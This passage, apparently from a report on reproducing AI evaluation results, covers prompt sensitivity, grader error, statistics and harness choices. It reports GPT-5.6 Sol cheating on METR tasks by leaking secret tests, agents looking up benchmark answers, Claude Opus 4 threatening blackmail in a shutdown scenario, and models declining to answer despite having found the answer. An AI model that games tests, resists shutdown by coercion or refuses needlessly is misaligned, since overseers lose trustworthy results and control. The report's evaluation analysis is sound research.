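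These examples involve models that are now very old, and newer ones might cope better. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested this by altering the questions in existing benchmarks without changing their meaning. The changes were typos, extra spaces, irrelevant context, stray characters and paraphrases. An AI judge reviewed most of a sample of the altered questions, and human experts reviewed the riskier changes. They found that 99.8% of the sampled questions kept all the crucial information.

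The table shows the largest drop within each kind of change, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Typos and spacing | Stray characters around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 1.9% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 | 9.3% | 0.8% | 4.8% | 5.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4% | 21.6% | 14.8% | 0.0% |

The typo figures are more relevant to everyday use than to reproducibility, since a second team will normally copy the questions from a file. Stray characters are a more likely problem, because two harnesses may well put different line breaks or quotation marks around a question. With stray characters added, the two commercial models lost less than 2%, far less than Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-5's weakness on paraphrases is more worrying, but Romanou and colleagues ran it with minimal reasoning, and it might do better with more.

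Small drops in score can still change a ranking when models have similar scores. Romanou and colleagues found that a single kind of change altered the order of the models in 63% of cases. They also attributed up to half of the variance in some models' results to the prompts. This is an upper limit because they ran each version of a question only once, so they could not separate the effect of the prompt from chance.

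After the model answers, the software has to find the answer in the text. A program that searches for "Answer: B" will miss "I'd go with the second option", even if both mean the same thing. Biderman and colleagues explain that evaluators often depend on such searches when an API doesn't provide token probabilities. A model update that makes answers more conversational could lower the score without any loss of knowledge.

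### Answer keys and automated graders

Some benchmarks have wrong answers in their answer keys. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 original airline tasks because an earlier review by Cuadron and colleagues (2025) had found errors in the other 24. The models' accuracy was much higher on those 26 tasks than on the full set. A team that uses only the 26 will therefore report a higher "τ-bench score" for the same model than a team that uses all 50.

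Biderman and colleagues describe a further difficulty with using a language model to grade open-ended answers. A grading program must recognize the same idea in different words, but the best tools for this are the models that evaluators want to test. Human graders are slow and expensive, and they also make mistakes.

The choice of grader can change a model's score by several percentage points, even when the answers are the same. Suppose a model answers 60% of the questions correctly. A grader that accepts 95% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones gives a score of 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 61%. A stricter grader that accepts 85% of the correct answers and 5% of the wrong ones gives 53%.

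If people mark a sample of the answers by hand, they can estimate these error rates and correct the score:

true score = (reported score − f) / (c − f)

where c is the share of correct answers that the grader accepts and f is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. For the strict grader this gives (0.53 − 0.05) / (0.85 − 0.05) = 60%, as it should.

The correction matters most in safety tests, where failures may be rare. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts and the grader wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, the reported failure rate will be around 1.1%, eleven times the true rate. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Feng and colleagues (2026) have developed a way to calibrate an imperfect AI judge for certifying that a failure rate is below a set limit.

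### One set of runs, three results

Evaluators can also get very different results from the same transcripts. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. When METR (2026) tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested on its ReAct harness.

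METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about a task's secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
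|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not reported |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, even though both come from the same runs. Each way of treating cheating has some logic behind it. A model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task, but it might have been able to do it honestly, so counting cheating as failure may underestimate its ability. Discarding those attempts seems fairer but leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Counting cheating as success measures how well the model can get a passing score by any means.

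METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. They depend on how much of the cheating METR detected, and METR thinks the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how much a model cheats. A second team that follows the standard method but misses a few cheating attempts could get a much longer time horizon.

The statistical model matters too, even without any cheating. METR fits a curve to each AI model's results:

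P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the time horizon, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function. In March, METR (2026) explained that its software had mistakenly penalized large values of β, which made all the curves too shallow. For strong models, a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so their time horizons came out too long. Correcting the mistake lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

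METR also tried other reasonable analysis choices on Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon was about 12 hours. When it counted all attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the time horizon fell to 9 hours, even though this change could only improve the model's record. The formula can fit an occasional failure on an easy task only by making the whole curve shallower. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and reaches 50% success at a shorter task length.

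In another check, METR left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, and Opus 4.6's time horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from a few AI research tasks. METR suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result. Contamination could also explain it, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 does well on similar tasks elsewhere.

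The task lengths are uncertain. In January, METR (2026) reported that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the lengths of the rest. METR's March analysis suggests that correcting for errors in the lengths might reduce the leading models' time horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

Most of these alternatives stay within METR's published confidence intervals, which are very wide. METR believes the choice of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty, often amounting to a factor of two in either direction. So a second team with its own tasks could easily get half or twice METR's figure.

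### How precise a score is

The standard error describes how far a score is likely to be from the average over many repetitions of the same kind of test. For questions marked right or wrong, it is √(p(1 − p) / n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. This is the formula that matched CAISI's 2.9 points for GLM-5.2. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score.

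The formula assumes that the questions are independent, and often they are not. MGSM, for example, contains 250 school mathematics problems in ten languages each. A model that misunderstands a problem in French will probably misunderstand it in German, so the 2,500 questions contain much less information than 2,500 separate problems would. Miller uses clustered standard errors, which add a term for questions that belong to the same group c:

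SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_{i≠j} (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

The extra term is positive when scores in the same group tend to fall on the same side of the average, s̄. For Anthropic models on MGSM, the term raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, the standard error tripled from 0.44 to 1.34.

When a model answers each of 200 questions five times, the 1,000 results are not independent. Miller therefore averages the five scores for each question and calculates the standard error from the 200 averages.

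Evaluators often seem to underestimate how much scores vary by chance. Messing (2026), cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found that the standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40–60% too small. A reported standard error of 2 points should then be between 3.3 and 5, and many apparent failures to reproduce a result would be ordinary noise.

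The right standard error also depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report also known as AI 800-3, distinguishes between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is the model's performance on the questions in the set. Generalized accuracy is its performance on all the similar questions that the set might have contained, which is harder to estimate because the choice of questions adds uncertainty. A second team that reruns the original questions is checking benchmark accuracy, for which the usual formula gives too large a standard error.

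Keller and colleagues recommend estimating generalized accuracy with generalized linear mixed models. A simple version uses the same equation as the item response theory in CAISI's test of GLM-5.2, which includes an ability for the AI model and a difficulty for each question. It treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve, so the analysis can estimate how much difficulty varies among questions in general, not just in this set.

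Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three benchmarks and found that this method often gave narrower confidence intervals than simple averages. But it needs stronger assumptions, and the narrower intervals are trustworthy only if those assumptions are roughly true.

Mixed models also separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the work, describes two sets of tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. One set tests whether models can answer questions about data in small tables, and the other tests whether they can tell if arguments are logically valid. The models answered individual table questions more consistently than individual logic questions, so scores on the logic questions would probably vary more from run to run.

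### Whether two scores agree

Suppose a developer reports 62% on a benchmark of 200 questions, and a second team runs the same questions and gets 55%. The simplest test treats the two results as independent samples. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 200 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 200) ≈ 4.9 points

The 7-point gap is about 1.4 times its standard error (z ≈ 1.4). This is below the usual significance threshold of 1.96, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

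But the two samples are not independent, because both teams used the same questions. If both have published their results for each question, anyone can make this table:

| | Second team right | Second team wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer right** | 100 | 24 |
| **Developer wrong** | 10 | 66 |

The teams got the same result on 166 questions, and these show no difference between them. On the other 34, the developer's run was right 24 times and the second team's 10 times. Miller's paired test gives each question a difference d of +1, −1 or 0. The average of d is (24 − 10) / 200 = 0.07, the same gap of 7 points. Its variance is 34/200 − 0.07² ≈ 0.165, so the standard error is

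√(0.165 / 200) ≈ 2.9 points

Now z is about 2.4, and the conclusion changes. If the two set-ups were equally good, the 34 disagreements should split roughly evenly, like 34 coin tosses. A split at least as uneven as 24 to 10, in either direction, would happen about 2.4% of the time.

Readers cannot learn this from the overall scores. The two runs could have scored the same 62% and 55% while disagreeing on 98 questions, with the developer's run correct on 56 of them and the second team's on the other 42. The paired standard error would then be 4.9 points, and the gap would again be consistent with chance. If a developer publishes only the 62%, others therefore cannot run the more sensitive paired test. Files of question-level results are small, and common log formats can store them.

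Two scores can differ even when a test fails to find a difference between them. In the unpaired test, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −3 to 17 points, so the true gap could still be large. To claim agreement, a team should choose a tolerance in advance and show that the whole interval lies within it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses limits of this kind and also compares two samples from the same model. There can be no real difference between those samples, so a method that finds one is faulty.

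Detecting a small gap between scores requires many questions. If the teams continued to disagree on about 17% of questions, they would need roughly 1,500 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of 3 points. Miller recommends doing this calculation before running the test. With only 200 questions, a second team can detect a serious problem but can't confirm a score to within a point or two.

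The paired test also doesn't explain the 7-point gap, but the teams can use it to choose which transcripts to read. They can start with the 24 questions that only the developer's run got right. If many of the second team's answers are correct but in an unexpected format, its answer extraction is at fault. If the model ran out of tokens halfway through its reasoning, the teams probably used different token limits.

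## Elicitation methods and what a replicator needs to know about them

Two careful teams can get different scores for the same model because they gave it different amounts of help. One may give the agent 100 million tokens and tools chosen for the task, while the other gives it 1 million tokens and a plain harness. Each team measures the model together with its harness and token budget, so a replicator has to match all three to reproduce the score.

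### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games in which players have to work out the rules and the goal for themselves. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports two best scores for Astra on the same semi-private games, 62.7% and 99.9%. It released both scores on the same day in September 2026.

The two harnesses differ in what they retain from the model's earlier work. In the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which replaces the older parts of a long history with a summary.

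| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

With reasoning switched off in the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 34 points higher than in its best run in the Standard harness, and the run cost less. In the Standard harness, Astra scored lower with low reasoning effort than with none. A team that used the right harness but the wrong effort setting could therefore get 17.5% when trying to reproduce a score of 62.7%.

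Readers can easily mix up scores from different harnesses. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, news coverage, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still eight times as high as Sol's score.

### What evaluators can change

**Prompts.** One sentence in a prompt can change how often a model answers. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine agent benchmarks. The prompt for one benchmark, AssistantBench, tells agents not to guess. Some models, such as Claude Opus 4.1, then declined to answer even when they had found the right information, because they weren't sure it was sufficient. A team that dropped the instruction would probably get a higher score from the same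 model.

**Tools.** ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. Tools can also let a model avoid the task. Kapoor and colleagues found agents searching for the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets, and looking up the answers.

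**Context management.** Long tasks fill a model's context window, and the harness determines what stays in it. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did better on the company's simulated networks when the harness used compaction, which replaces earlier context with a summary. A replicator needs to know when compaction starts and what writes the summary. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a UK AISI study of seven benchmarks, started compaction at 130,000 tokens and had a model write the summary.

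**Attempts.** Developers allow different numbers of attempts. A comparison of their reports by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, lists five attempts in a virology test by Anthropic, 12 in OpenAI's hacking challenges and 10 to 50 in Google DeepMind's hacking tests. If one success is enough and the attempts are independent, the chance of solving a task in k attempts is

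P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

where p is the chance on each attempt. A model with a 5% chance per attempt would solve the task 23% of the time with five attempts, 46% with 12 and 92% with 50. OpenAI suggests also reporting the expected cost of a success. If each attempt costs $10, a success costs $200 on average, which some attackers could easily afford.

**Feedback.** McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers in a single run and counted the run as a success if any answer was right. On the expert-level questions of Humanity's Last Exam, about 24% of first answers were correct, judging from their figures. Allowing more submissions raised the success rate to about 33% without feedback, and to about 50% when the model received feedback on whether each answer was right. The 50% is a generous measure of knowledge, since experts normally can't keep submitting answers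 until they are told one is correct. Feedback is more realistic in hacking tests because attackers can often see whether an attack has worked.

**Token budget.** In UK AISI's tests on simulated company networks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, according to OpenAI, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. UK AISI expects that a larger budget would probably improve it further. In later results, McFadyen and colleagues report that three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens on "The Last Ones", the 32-step network attack. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off, probably because it could not get any further, and so had Claude Mythos Preview, which had already completed most of the steps.

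On other benchmarks, the gain depended heavily on the starting budget:

| Benchmark | Typical published budget (tokens) | Budget tested | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
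| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The FrontierMath gain is very uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems. Budget can still matter on the two software benchmarks, despite their small gains. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports an improvement of about 25% on those benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens, and published evaluations often already allow more than that. On HealthBench, by contrast, even a budget hundreds of times larger made almost no difference.

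A low token limit affects long tasks first. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. No model it tested completed "The Last Ones" with less than 30 million tokens, so a team with a 10 million token limit would have reported that none could. When AISI raised the limit for shorter hacking tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of task that the best models complete 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours to 14. The trend in that length over the past year also became about 60% steeper.

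A second team can check whether a score was still rising when the budget ran out. McFadyen and colleagues calculate

g = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

which gives the rate of improvement in percentage points per tenfold increase in budget. They treat anything below 1 as levelling off. A model that scores 40% with 5 million tokens and 43% with 10 million has a g of about 10, so its 43% is only a lower bound. More effort does not always help, however. In most of the comparisons by Kapoor and colleagues, higher reasoning effort reduced accuracy.

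**Fine-tuning and safeguards.** Refusals can hide a model's capabilities, as in the hacking test where Claude Fable 5 scored 0%. Some developers therefore test a "helpful-only" version, trained not to refuse. Fine-tuning can also improve a model's performance on a particular kind of task. To reproduce either kind of result, an outsider needs either the modified model or the training data, the settings and permission to train the original. Appendix 3.4 of the European Commission's Code of Practice says that evaluation teams should have access, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safety measures.

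### Rankings and scores on an agent leaderboard

When a second team uses a different harness, it may still be able to confirm which model is better. Whether it can depends on the benchmark. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 29,923 runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which by then covered 54 models and 13 harnesses. They estimated how reliably each benchmark ranks models on a scale from 0 to 1:

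reliability = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × task)/t + V(model × harness)/h + V(rest)/(t × h)]

V(model) is the variance from lasting differences between models. The next two terms measure how much a model's relative performance depends on the task and on the harness. There are t tasks and h harnesses.

Reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for ranking fixed pairs of model and harness, but only between 0.148 and 0.841 for ranking the models themselves. Adding tasks barely helps when most of the error comes from the harness, because more tasks don't reduce that error. On Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, even an infinite number of tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings only from 0.148 to 0.153.

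Hardy and colleagues also estimated how well model rankings agree between two harnesses. Agreement ranged from 0.151 on Online Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents try to reproduce the results of published research from its code and data. These estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three harnesses. For example, the 95% interval for Online Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577.

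Even on CORE-Bench, a second team with its own harness could confirm that one model beats another but fail to reproduce either model's score. OpenAI notes that switching the harness to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, changed both performance and cost on that benchmark. If a harness raises every model's score equally, the ranking stays the same.

Two harnesses can also reach the same total score by succeeding on different tasks. Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that success on particular tasks varies more between harnesses than between models. Two teams using different harnesses may therefore often get different results on individual tasks even when their overall scores match.

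### A fixed harness or the strongest one

Evaluators disagree about whether to give every model the same harness or to build the best one they can for each. In its playbook for outside evaluators, OpenAI argues that the choice should depend on the claim:

| Claim | Suitable harness | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| A system can do a certain kind of task | The strongest credible set-up, with the tools and budget a capable user would have | Harness, tools, elicitation guidance, budget, cost, and why the set-up suits the claim |
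| One system outperforms another | One shared harness, or a fixed group chosen in advance, with the same tasks, scoring and budget | The shared set-up, efficiency and known limitations |
| Safeguards withstand a certain kind of attacker | A set-up that matches the attacker's assumed skill and resources | Safeguards tested, general approach, and effort allowed |

A fixed harness is easier to repeat, and it makes differences between models easier to interpret. METR uses the same tasks, scoring and small set of harnesses for every model in a batch. When it moved to new testing software, it disclosed the change and retested models.

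But the same harness may suit some models better than others. OpenAI trains its models to use their earlier reasoning, and ARC Prize's Standard harness does not preserve it. ARC Prize defends the design by arguing that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. That is a reasonable standard for measuring general intelligence, but the resulting scores are a poor guide to what Astra can do for a customer using OpenAI's own software. ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses and labels them clearly.

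In tests for dangerous capabilities, using the strongest set-up matters more than using a standard one, because an attacker won't stick to a standard harness. Appendix 3.2 of the European Commission's Code requires at least state-of-the-art elicitation that minimizes the risk of underestimating a model's capabilities or being deceived by the model. Companies must at least match the elicitation abilities of the people likely to misuse the model in the scenario under study. Their elicitation must also match the model's expected use, for example by giving the model tools equivalent to those it is expected to have.

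A second team therefore needs to know which attacker the company had in mind, because a lone amateur and a well-funded group could get very different results from the same model. McFadyen and colleagues suggest using the whole range of budgets, since performance at low budgets indicates what people with few resources could do, and performance at high budgets what well-resourced groups could do.

Company reports don't always contain enough detail to check this. The Future of Life Institute compared eight developers against Appendix 3.2 and found elicitation methods in the reports of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It entered "Not Mentioned" for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, though those five may have used such methods without reporting them. Even OpenAI's report on GPT-5 did not specify which tests used its custom training, harnesses and prompts.

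Strong elicitation can also inflate a score. Suppose a team tries 20 equally good prompts, and each score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best score will be almost 4 points too high on average. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore advises evaluators to record every iteration, including what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. A second team can then see how many attempts it took to find the final set-up.

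The network also recommends tuning on one set of tasks and reporting the score on another. As a rule of thumb, 70–80% of the tasks are for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. This prevents evaluators from fitting the prompt to the test, but it leaves few tasks for the final score when the benchmark is small. CORE-Bench Hard has 45 tasks, so holding out a quarter leaves about 11. A score of 50% on 11 tasks has a standard error of 15 points, which is too large for most comparisons. If another benchmark has similar tasks, tuning on that one would leave all 45 tasks for the final score.

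As a compromise, McFadyen and colleagues applied the same three methods (larger budgets, compaction and repeated submissions) to every model in their main experiment. Other teams can copy this set-up fairly easily, and it gives a lower bound on what the models can do. For a decision about release, evaluators would ideally run both a simple shared harness and the strongest one they can build, although publishing the stronger harness may help attackers.

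### When an outsider gets a lower score

Suppose a developer reports 70% on an agent benchmark and an outsider gets 50%, a gap too large to be chance. The developer's score may be too high because the model had been exposed to the answers, it exploited flaws in the scoring, or the prompt was tuned to the test. Or the outsider may have drawn out less of the model's ability by using a smaller budget, a harness that loses information, or a version of the model that refuses more often. A replicator can't tell which of these explanations apply from the two scores alone.

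After GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI staff read its attempts and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters (OpenAI, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). When they switched on retained reasoning and compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

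OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, and it reports only the combined effect of the two settings. Still, its explanation holds up well, since ARC Prize later found an even larger gain in percentage points for Astra with a harness that used the same two features. The low score was correct for the official harness, but it underestimated what GPT-5.6 Sol could do with the settings OpenAI uses in its own products.

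Kapoor and colleagues found through automated log analysis that a harness for the customer-service benchmark τ-bench had leaked data that invalidated its results. They excluded the harness from their analysis, although they had already spent a significant amount on those runs. Testing the same models without the leak would probably have produced lower but more accurate scores.

Several checks can help to separate the explanations:

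- **A shared baseline.** Both teams run the same simple harness with the same tasks, budget and grader. If their scores still differ, the cause is probably the model version, its safeguards or the way the servers run it. For its own models, OpenAI asks capability evaluators to include at least a baseline run in Codex, its programming agent.
- **Swapped harnesses.** Each team runs the other's harness. This shows whether the gap comes from the harness or from something else.
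- **Matched budgets.** The teams compare scores at several token limits instead of one. If the outsider's score reaches 70% at the developer's budget, the original result stands.
- **Transcript review.** Reviewers look at how successful and failed runs ended. Leaked answers suggest an inflated score, while lost files, refusals and exhausted budgets suggest weak elicitation.
- **New tasks.** Both harnesses run on similar tasks that neither team used for tuning. An advantage that comes from better elicitation should persist, while one that comes from memorized answers should shrink.

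Swapping the harnesses might produce these scores:

| | Developer's harness | Outsider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer runs the test** | 70% | 52% |
| **Outsider runs the test** | 69% | 50% |

Here the harness explains almost the whole gap. If the developer had scored about 70% with both harnesses and the outsider about 50%, the teams would need to compare their model versions, servers and graders instead. But the table doesn't show whether the higher score from the developer's harness is valid. A harness that leaks answers would produce the same pattern, so the teams still need to read transcripts or try new tasks.

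Some failures are easy to miss without transcripts. Kapoor and colleagues warn that harnesses can fail silently, making a model look weaker than it is. When OpenAI removed one setting from its API for two models, several harnesses stopped working.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to compare early results with the developer's published scores and to investigate large discrepancies. This catches faulty installations, but it can also bias the outcome, because an evaluator who looks for bugs only when the score is too low will tend to stop once the score matches the developer's figure. Successful runs therefore need as much scrutiny as low-scoring ones.

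### Guidance from the developer

Outside evaluators often depend on the developer to get a model's best performance. OpenAI says it gives evaluators specific guidance on how to elicit maximum performance. The ARC-AGI-3 case shows why such help is valuable. OpenAI's staff knew how they had trained GPT-5.6 Sol to use its earlier reasoning, while outsiders might have taken much longer to find the problem.

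The drawback is that developers benefit from high scores on some tests but not on others. A high score on a puzzle benchmark is good publicity, while a high score on a hacking test may delay a release. A developer might therefore give better advice for the puzzle benchmark than for the hacking test, even unintentionally. Nothing in OpenAI's playbook suggests that this has happened, but an outsider who relies entirely on its guidance would struggle to notice if it had.

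Relying on the developer's set-up also makes a second result less independent, because both teams may repeat the same mistake if the developer supplies the harness, the prompts and the advice. The European Commission's Code addresses part of this problem by requiring companies to give outside evaluators adequate information, time and computing budgets, including enough for long runs and reruns. It also bars companies from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of outside tests without the evaluators' express permission.

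Evaluators can reduce their dependence on the developer by testing the model with their own set-up first, then following the developer's guidance and publishing both scores. If the guidance raises the score, they can read the transcripts to see why. If it makes no difference, the guidance may be poor, or the evaluators may already have found most of what the model can do. Running their own set-up with a larger budget would help them tell which.

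## Peer review and independent replication

An outsider can check an evaluation by reading the report or by rerunning the evaluation. Reading takes much less work, and it can uncover design flaws that a rerun would repeat. But a reader has to trust that the team's software did what the report describes, while a rerun tests this directly. The Code of Practice treats the two as alternatives, since its first example of evidence for reproducibility is successful peer review or reproduction by independent third parties.

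### What reviewers can find by reading

In July 2025, UK AISI criticized research on "scheming", which tests whether AI models secretly do things that people don't want. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, UK AISI found that many of these studies relied on anecdotes, lacked hypotheses and control conditions, and drew exaggerated conclusions. It compared them to 1970s research in which scientists misread anecdotes about chimpanzees using sign language.

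In one of the best-known scheming experiments, Anthropic researchers gave AI models access to a fictional user's emails, which showed that he planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair. Most news coverage did not emphasize that the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and had tried repeatedly, closing off the model's other options as they went.

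A second team using the study's emails and prompts would probably also see models resort to blackmail. The dispute is about what that result means, which readers can judge from a full account of how the researchers built the scenario. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, told Transformer that he had designed the demonstration to be shocking in order to educate people about the risks. Such a demonstration is good evidence that a model can blackmail someone, but it doesn't reliably indicate how often a model would.

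Reading a paper is much less useful for finding mistakes in its software. For example, someone who checked only METR's published formula for time horizons would have missed the coding mistake that inflated the results.

| Question | By reading | By rerunning the same test |
|---|---|---|
| Does the test measure the skill it is supposed to? | Often | No |
| Do the conclusions follow from the scores? | Yes | No |
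| Does the software do what the report describes? | Only with the code | Often |
| Did the report leave out an important setting? | Sometimes | Usually |
| How much does the score vary by chance? | Only if the team reported it | Yes, with enough runs |

Even a reader who doesn't rerun an evaluation needs more than the final score. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) lists what it takes to assess common safety claims. If a company claims that its model refuses 94% of harmful requests, a reviewer needs the requests, the judge's instructions, the scoring rules and the exact model version. If it claims that experts found the model gave no dangerous help with weapons above some threshold, the reviewer needs the experts' procedure and the reason for the threshold. According to the paper, companies almost never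 publish that procedure or reason.

### Peer review at conferences

AI researchers publish mainly at conferences. NeurIPS, one of the largest, has had a separate track for datasets and benchmarks since 2021, and in 2025 it required authors to submit their data and code with the paper. Reviewers can inspect these materials, but they are volunteers with several papers each, and few have the time or computing budget to rerun a benchmark on a dozen models. Acceptance normally means that experts found the design and reporting sound, not that anyone else got the same scores.

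ACM awards one badge when authors make their materials available, another when reviewers have examined the materials, and a third when other people have confirmed the results. Authors can show proprietary materials to reviewers without publishing them.

System cards usually appear without peer review. Developers tend to publish them when they release the model, while NeurIPS takes about four months to decide on a paper. OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra in about three months, so on that schedule, reviews of Sol's system card would have arrived after Astra's release. Reviewers would also need prompts, attack methods and internal model versions that companies keep secret. The Code doesn't require peer review, so developers have little reason to accept the delay.

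Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS to set stricter rules for papers that claim a model is safe enough. They argue that current practice is backwards, because researchers can rerun an ordinary image-recognition test from public code and data, but often get only a summary of the tests behind a release decision. Under their proposal, authors would list every safety claim and choose one of three levels of disclosure:

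| Disclosure | What authors share | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Prompts, code, scoring rules and model version, with enough detail for a rerun | Ordinary scientific conclusions |
| Controlled | The same kinds of material, but only with a confidential panel or approved auditors | Strong but qualified conclusions |
| Restricted | The claim, and the reasons why even confidential review is impossible | Background only, not a claim that a model is below a danger threshold |

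The restricted level is the most original part of the proposal. Authors could still withhold dangerous material, but they would have to weaken their conclusions accordingly. The main drawback is that the rules would apply only to papers submitted to NeurIPS, so a company could avoid them by putting the same claim in a system card.

### Outside reviews of risk reports

Some developers ask outsiders to review the reports in which they argue that a model's risks are acceptable. METR reviewed a 2025 report by Anthropic on whether its models might act against the company's wishes in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. METR endorsed Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low but not zero, although it had doubts about some of the evidence and arguments. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, Anthropic's April 2026 policy commits the company to publishing risk reports with minimal redactions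 and giving outside reviewers private versions.

A reviewer with a private version of a company's report can judge whether the redacted passages support the conclusion, which the public can't do. But the reviewer still relies on the company's account of its tests. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR therefore also ran its own tests. The participating developers gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each developer, and the developers approved which non-public information could appear in the public version.

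The public may be unable to reproduce a model's main results even after several outside checks. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic published a technical report and a risk report, and UK AISI and another British group published their own evaluations. Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that key parts of the risk report remain redacted and that its capability results depend largely on internal methods. They chose this example because they consider it the most cooperative disclosure that outsiders can currently observe.

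### Confirming a result or testing the claim another way

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) sorts outside assessments by purpose. The Forum is an industry body of leading AI developers, so its report describes what its members do or consider doing. In a confirmatory assessment, outsiders check the developer's own evaluation and may rerun its tests (replication testing). In a robustness assessment, they test the developer's safety claim with their own methods.

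| Assessment | What the outsiders do | What they can find | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication testing (confirmatory) | Rerun key tests with the original prompts and scoring | Coding errors, sensitivity to small changes in prompts, biased scoring | Costly, and needs nearly the same model and full documentation |
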